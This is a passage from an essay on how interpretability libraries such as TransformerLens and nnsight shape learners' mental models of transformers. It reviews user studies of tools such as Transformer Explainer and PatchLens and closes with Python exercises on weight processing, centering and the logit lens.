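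Sorva recommends making such hidden concepts explicit and letting students manipulate them. In Sorva's software, students play the part of the computer and carry out a program step by step on the screen. Interviews showed that students understood this exercise in six ways. The most limited was to see it as learning to manipulate graphics, and the richest was to see it as learning to program by understanding how programs run. Sorva argues that the exercise is worthwhile only for students who understand it in a rich way. Similarly, a student could finish a TransformerLens tutorial having learned mainly the names of hooks.

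The comparison with programming has limits. Every correct implementation of a programming language follows the same rules, whereas TransformerLens describes models that other people built and trained. A notional transformer also covers only mechanics, such as which layers can read a vector, not what a head has learned. ARENA students already write PyTorch, while the Edinburgh group taught children and trainee primary school teachers. That group never tested its approach against another, and some learners found Logo harder than the group had expected.

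Fincher and colleagues quote a suggestion by Krishnamurthi and Fisler that two programming languages are similar to the extent that a notional machine for one accurately describes the other. Teachers could use the same test to choose which models to teach after GPT-2, because some rules that hold for GPT-2 fail in other models. In Pythia, attention doesn't run before the MLP. In Llama, the mean of the residual stream matters, and in Gemma 2, adding a constant to every logit can change the output.

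### Controlled studies of beginners

The strongest evidence about how people learn transformers comes from experiments with web tools for the general public. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) built *Transformer Explainer*, a tool that runs GPT-2 in the browser and draws how data flows through it. They randomly assigned people who knew little about generative AI to the tool, a blog post or a video series, and gave them up to 45 minutes to study before a seven-question quiz. Among the 90 people in the final analysis, those who used the tool answered 73% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for both). People who watched the videos rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored no better than the blog's readers.

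Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, some for failing questions about the material they had just used. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than what they studied, which makes the result somewhat weaker than it looks.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared Transformer Explainer with a tool closer to nnsight. The tool, also called PatchLens, runs models on NDIF and shows the logit lens as a grid of words, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Users patch an activation by dragging a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. The 61 participants had no formal background in AI.

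| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 people | 1 person |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble using the interface | 35% | 10% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct answers runs from 2.78 fewer with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study therefore can't show which tool taught more, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

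A tool's vocabulary can affect such a comparison. All four answer choices for one question referred to the model's weights, a term that appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the PatchLens lessons, and that question accounted for a quarter of the gap. A comparison of TransformerLens and nnsight would face the same problem, because a question about `hook_resid_mid` tests whether students know the name as well as the idea.

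PatchLens users often kept the form of the tutorial's examples and changed the content. One example asks for a favorite color that the user supposedly mentioned earlier, and a participant changed it to a favorite kind of pet. If people learn from library tutorials this way, they will tend to keep asking the questions those tutorials demonstrate, such as which component contributed most to a logit.

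### Evidence closer to the libraries

The nearest thing to a study of students using a library is a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran before they designed PatchLens. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used a Python notebook to apply the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B on NDIF. Nine of the ten who completed it found signs of potentially interesting behavior on their own prompts. But the students had to read function signatures and chain Python calls even for simple questions, and they struggled to connect the heatmap to the residual stream. They were also confused that the model predicts a next token at every position.

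Some participants lost confidence, and they were the ones who had started out the most confident. One, who had a computer science background, reported, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a correction, because the same participants were making competent observations. That is plausible, but the workshop had no knowledge test to confirm it.

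None of the reported confusions involved folding or centering. Complete beginners have more basic problems, so these conventions probably matter more for students who already know what a residual stream is and have begun to draw conclusions from its values.

Researchers evaluating a course could follow its students for months. Northeastern University invited students in its course to join a study of learning outcomes, but no results seem to be public yet.

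Documentation provides weaker, indirect evidence, because its warnings don't show how many people get confused. TransformerLens's short introduction tells users that the new loader's logits and activations match HuggingFace's rather than the older class's, presumably because its maintainers expect the difference to confuse people. Tuned Lens's documentation warns that its GPT-2 tutorial will be very hard to follow for anyone who doesn't already know TransformerLens.

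Questions in issue trackers and forums can reveal specific misunderstandings, but they're a biased sample because people don't ask about mistakes they haven't noticed. Someone whose logits don't match HuggingFace's has a reason to ask, and a maintainer can then explain centering. The sample misses people who draw a false conclusion from the zero mean that centering produces.

No known study compares what students learn from TransformerLens with what they learn from nnsight or from plain HuggingFace code. The claim that these libraries shape mental models therefore rests mostly on the libraries' conventions and the analogy with programming. Researchers could test it by teaching two groups the same material, one with processed weights in TransformerLens and the other with nnsight. Both groups would then predict the results of interventions on a model neither had used. Scoring these predictions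 would avoid favoring the group that had learned a particular set of names.

### Exercises that expose the conventions

In the meantime, students can test their own mental models with these four exercises. They should write down a prediction before running each one, because almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards.

The first exercise loads GPT-2 with and without processing. It uses the older class because many existing tutorials do:

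```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

prompt = "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"
processed = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
raw = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gpt2")

logits_p, cache_p = processed.run_with_cache(prompt)
logits_r, cache_r = raw.run_with_cache(prompt)

for name in ["hook_resid_post", "attn.hook_pattern", "attn.hook_z", "mlp.hook_post"]:
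    diff = cache_r["blocks.5." + name] - cache_p["blocks.5." + name]
    print(name, diff.abs().max().item())
```

The student predicts which of these differ, along with the logits and log probabilities, and what form each difference takes:

| Quantity | Difference between the two models |
| --- | --- |
| Logits | one number per position, the same for every token |
| Log probabilities | only rounding |
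| Residual stream | one number per position, the same for all 768 coordinates |
| Attention pattern | only rounding |
| `z` | one vector per head, the same at every position |
| MLP neurons | only rounding |

The pattern of a difference is more informative than its size. For the residual stream, `diff.std(-1)` should be close to zero, which shows that only the mean has changed. For `z`, `diff.std(1)` should be close to zero because the missing value bias is the same at every position. Rounding errors in the residual stream may be larger at the first position, where GPT-2's vector is unusually long.

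The second exercise computes the attribution of block 9's attention layer in both models:

```python
mary = raw.to_single_token(" Mary")
john = raw.to_single_token(" John")

def attribution(cache, direction):
    out = cache["blocks.9.hook_attn_out"][0, -1]
    out = (out - out.mean()) / cache["ln_final.hook_scale"][0, -1]
    return (out @ direction).item()

U_p = processed.W_U
U_r = raw.W_U * raw.ln_final.w[:, None]   # apply the gain by hand

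for cache, U in [(cache_p, U_p), (cache_r, U_r)]:
    print(attribution(cache, U[:, mary] - U[:, john]), attribution(cache, U[:, mary]))
```

The first number on each line is the attribution to " Mary" over " John" and should be the same for both models. The second is the attribution to " Mary" alone, which should differ because only the processed model has a centered unembedding. Removing `raw.ln_final.w[:, None]` from the code should make the first numbers differ too.

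The third exercise adds a model with RMSNorm, Qwen3, and one that also caps its logits, Gemma 2. TransformerLens avoids centering where it would change a model's predictions, so the student makes equivalent changes by hand to see why:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

def drop_mean(x, hook):
    return x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)

def raise_all(x, hook):
    return x + 5

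edits = [("ln_final.hook_in", drop_mean), ("unembed.hook_out", raise_all)]

for name in ["gpt2", "Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B", "google/gemma-2-2b"]:
    model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(name)
    before = model(prompt).log_softmax(-1)
    for edit in edits:
        after = model.run_with_hooks(prompt, fwd_hooks=[edit]).log_softmax(-1)
        print(name, edit[0], (after - before).abs().max().item())
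```

Gemma requires a HuggingFace access token. The student should fill in this table first:

| Model | Log probabilities after removing the mean | Log probabilities after adding 5 to every logit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | same | same |
| Qwen3 | change | same |
| Gemma 2 | change | change |

"Same" means equal up to rounding. The changes in the middle column may be small. For example, if the mean of the final residual vector is a tenth of its root mean square, subtracting the mean rotates the vector by only about 6 degrees. A result of exactly zero probably means a hook name is misspelled.

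In the last exercise, the student finds the residual stream after block 5 in nnsight and compares it with both versions from the first exercise:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

gpt2 = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with gpt2.trace(prompt):
    stream = gpt2.transformer.h[5].output.save()
    lens = gpt2.lm_head(gpt2.transformer.ln_f(stream)).save()
    no_norm = gpt2.lm_head(stream).save()

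for model in [raw, processed]:
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(prompt, prepend_bos=False)
    diff = stream.cpu() - cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"].cpu()
    print(diff.mean(-1), diff.std(-1))
```

Both printed values should be close to zero for `raw`, but only the standard deviation should be for `processed`. `lens` is the usual logit lens, and `no_norm` follows the simplified formula from the Northeastern tutorial, so comparing their probabilities shows the effect of leaving out the final norm. Forgetting `prepend_bos=False` raises an error because the two tensors then have different lengths.
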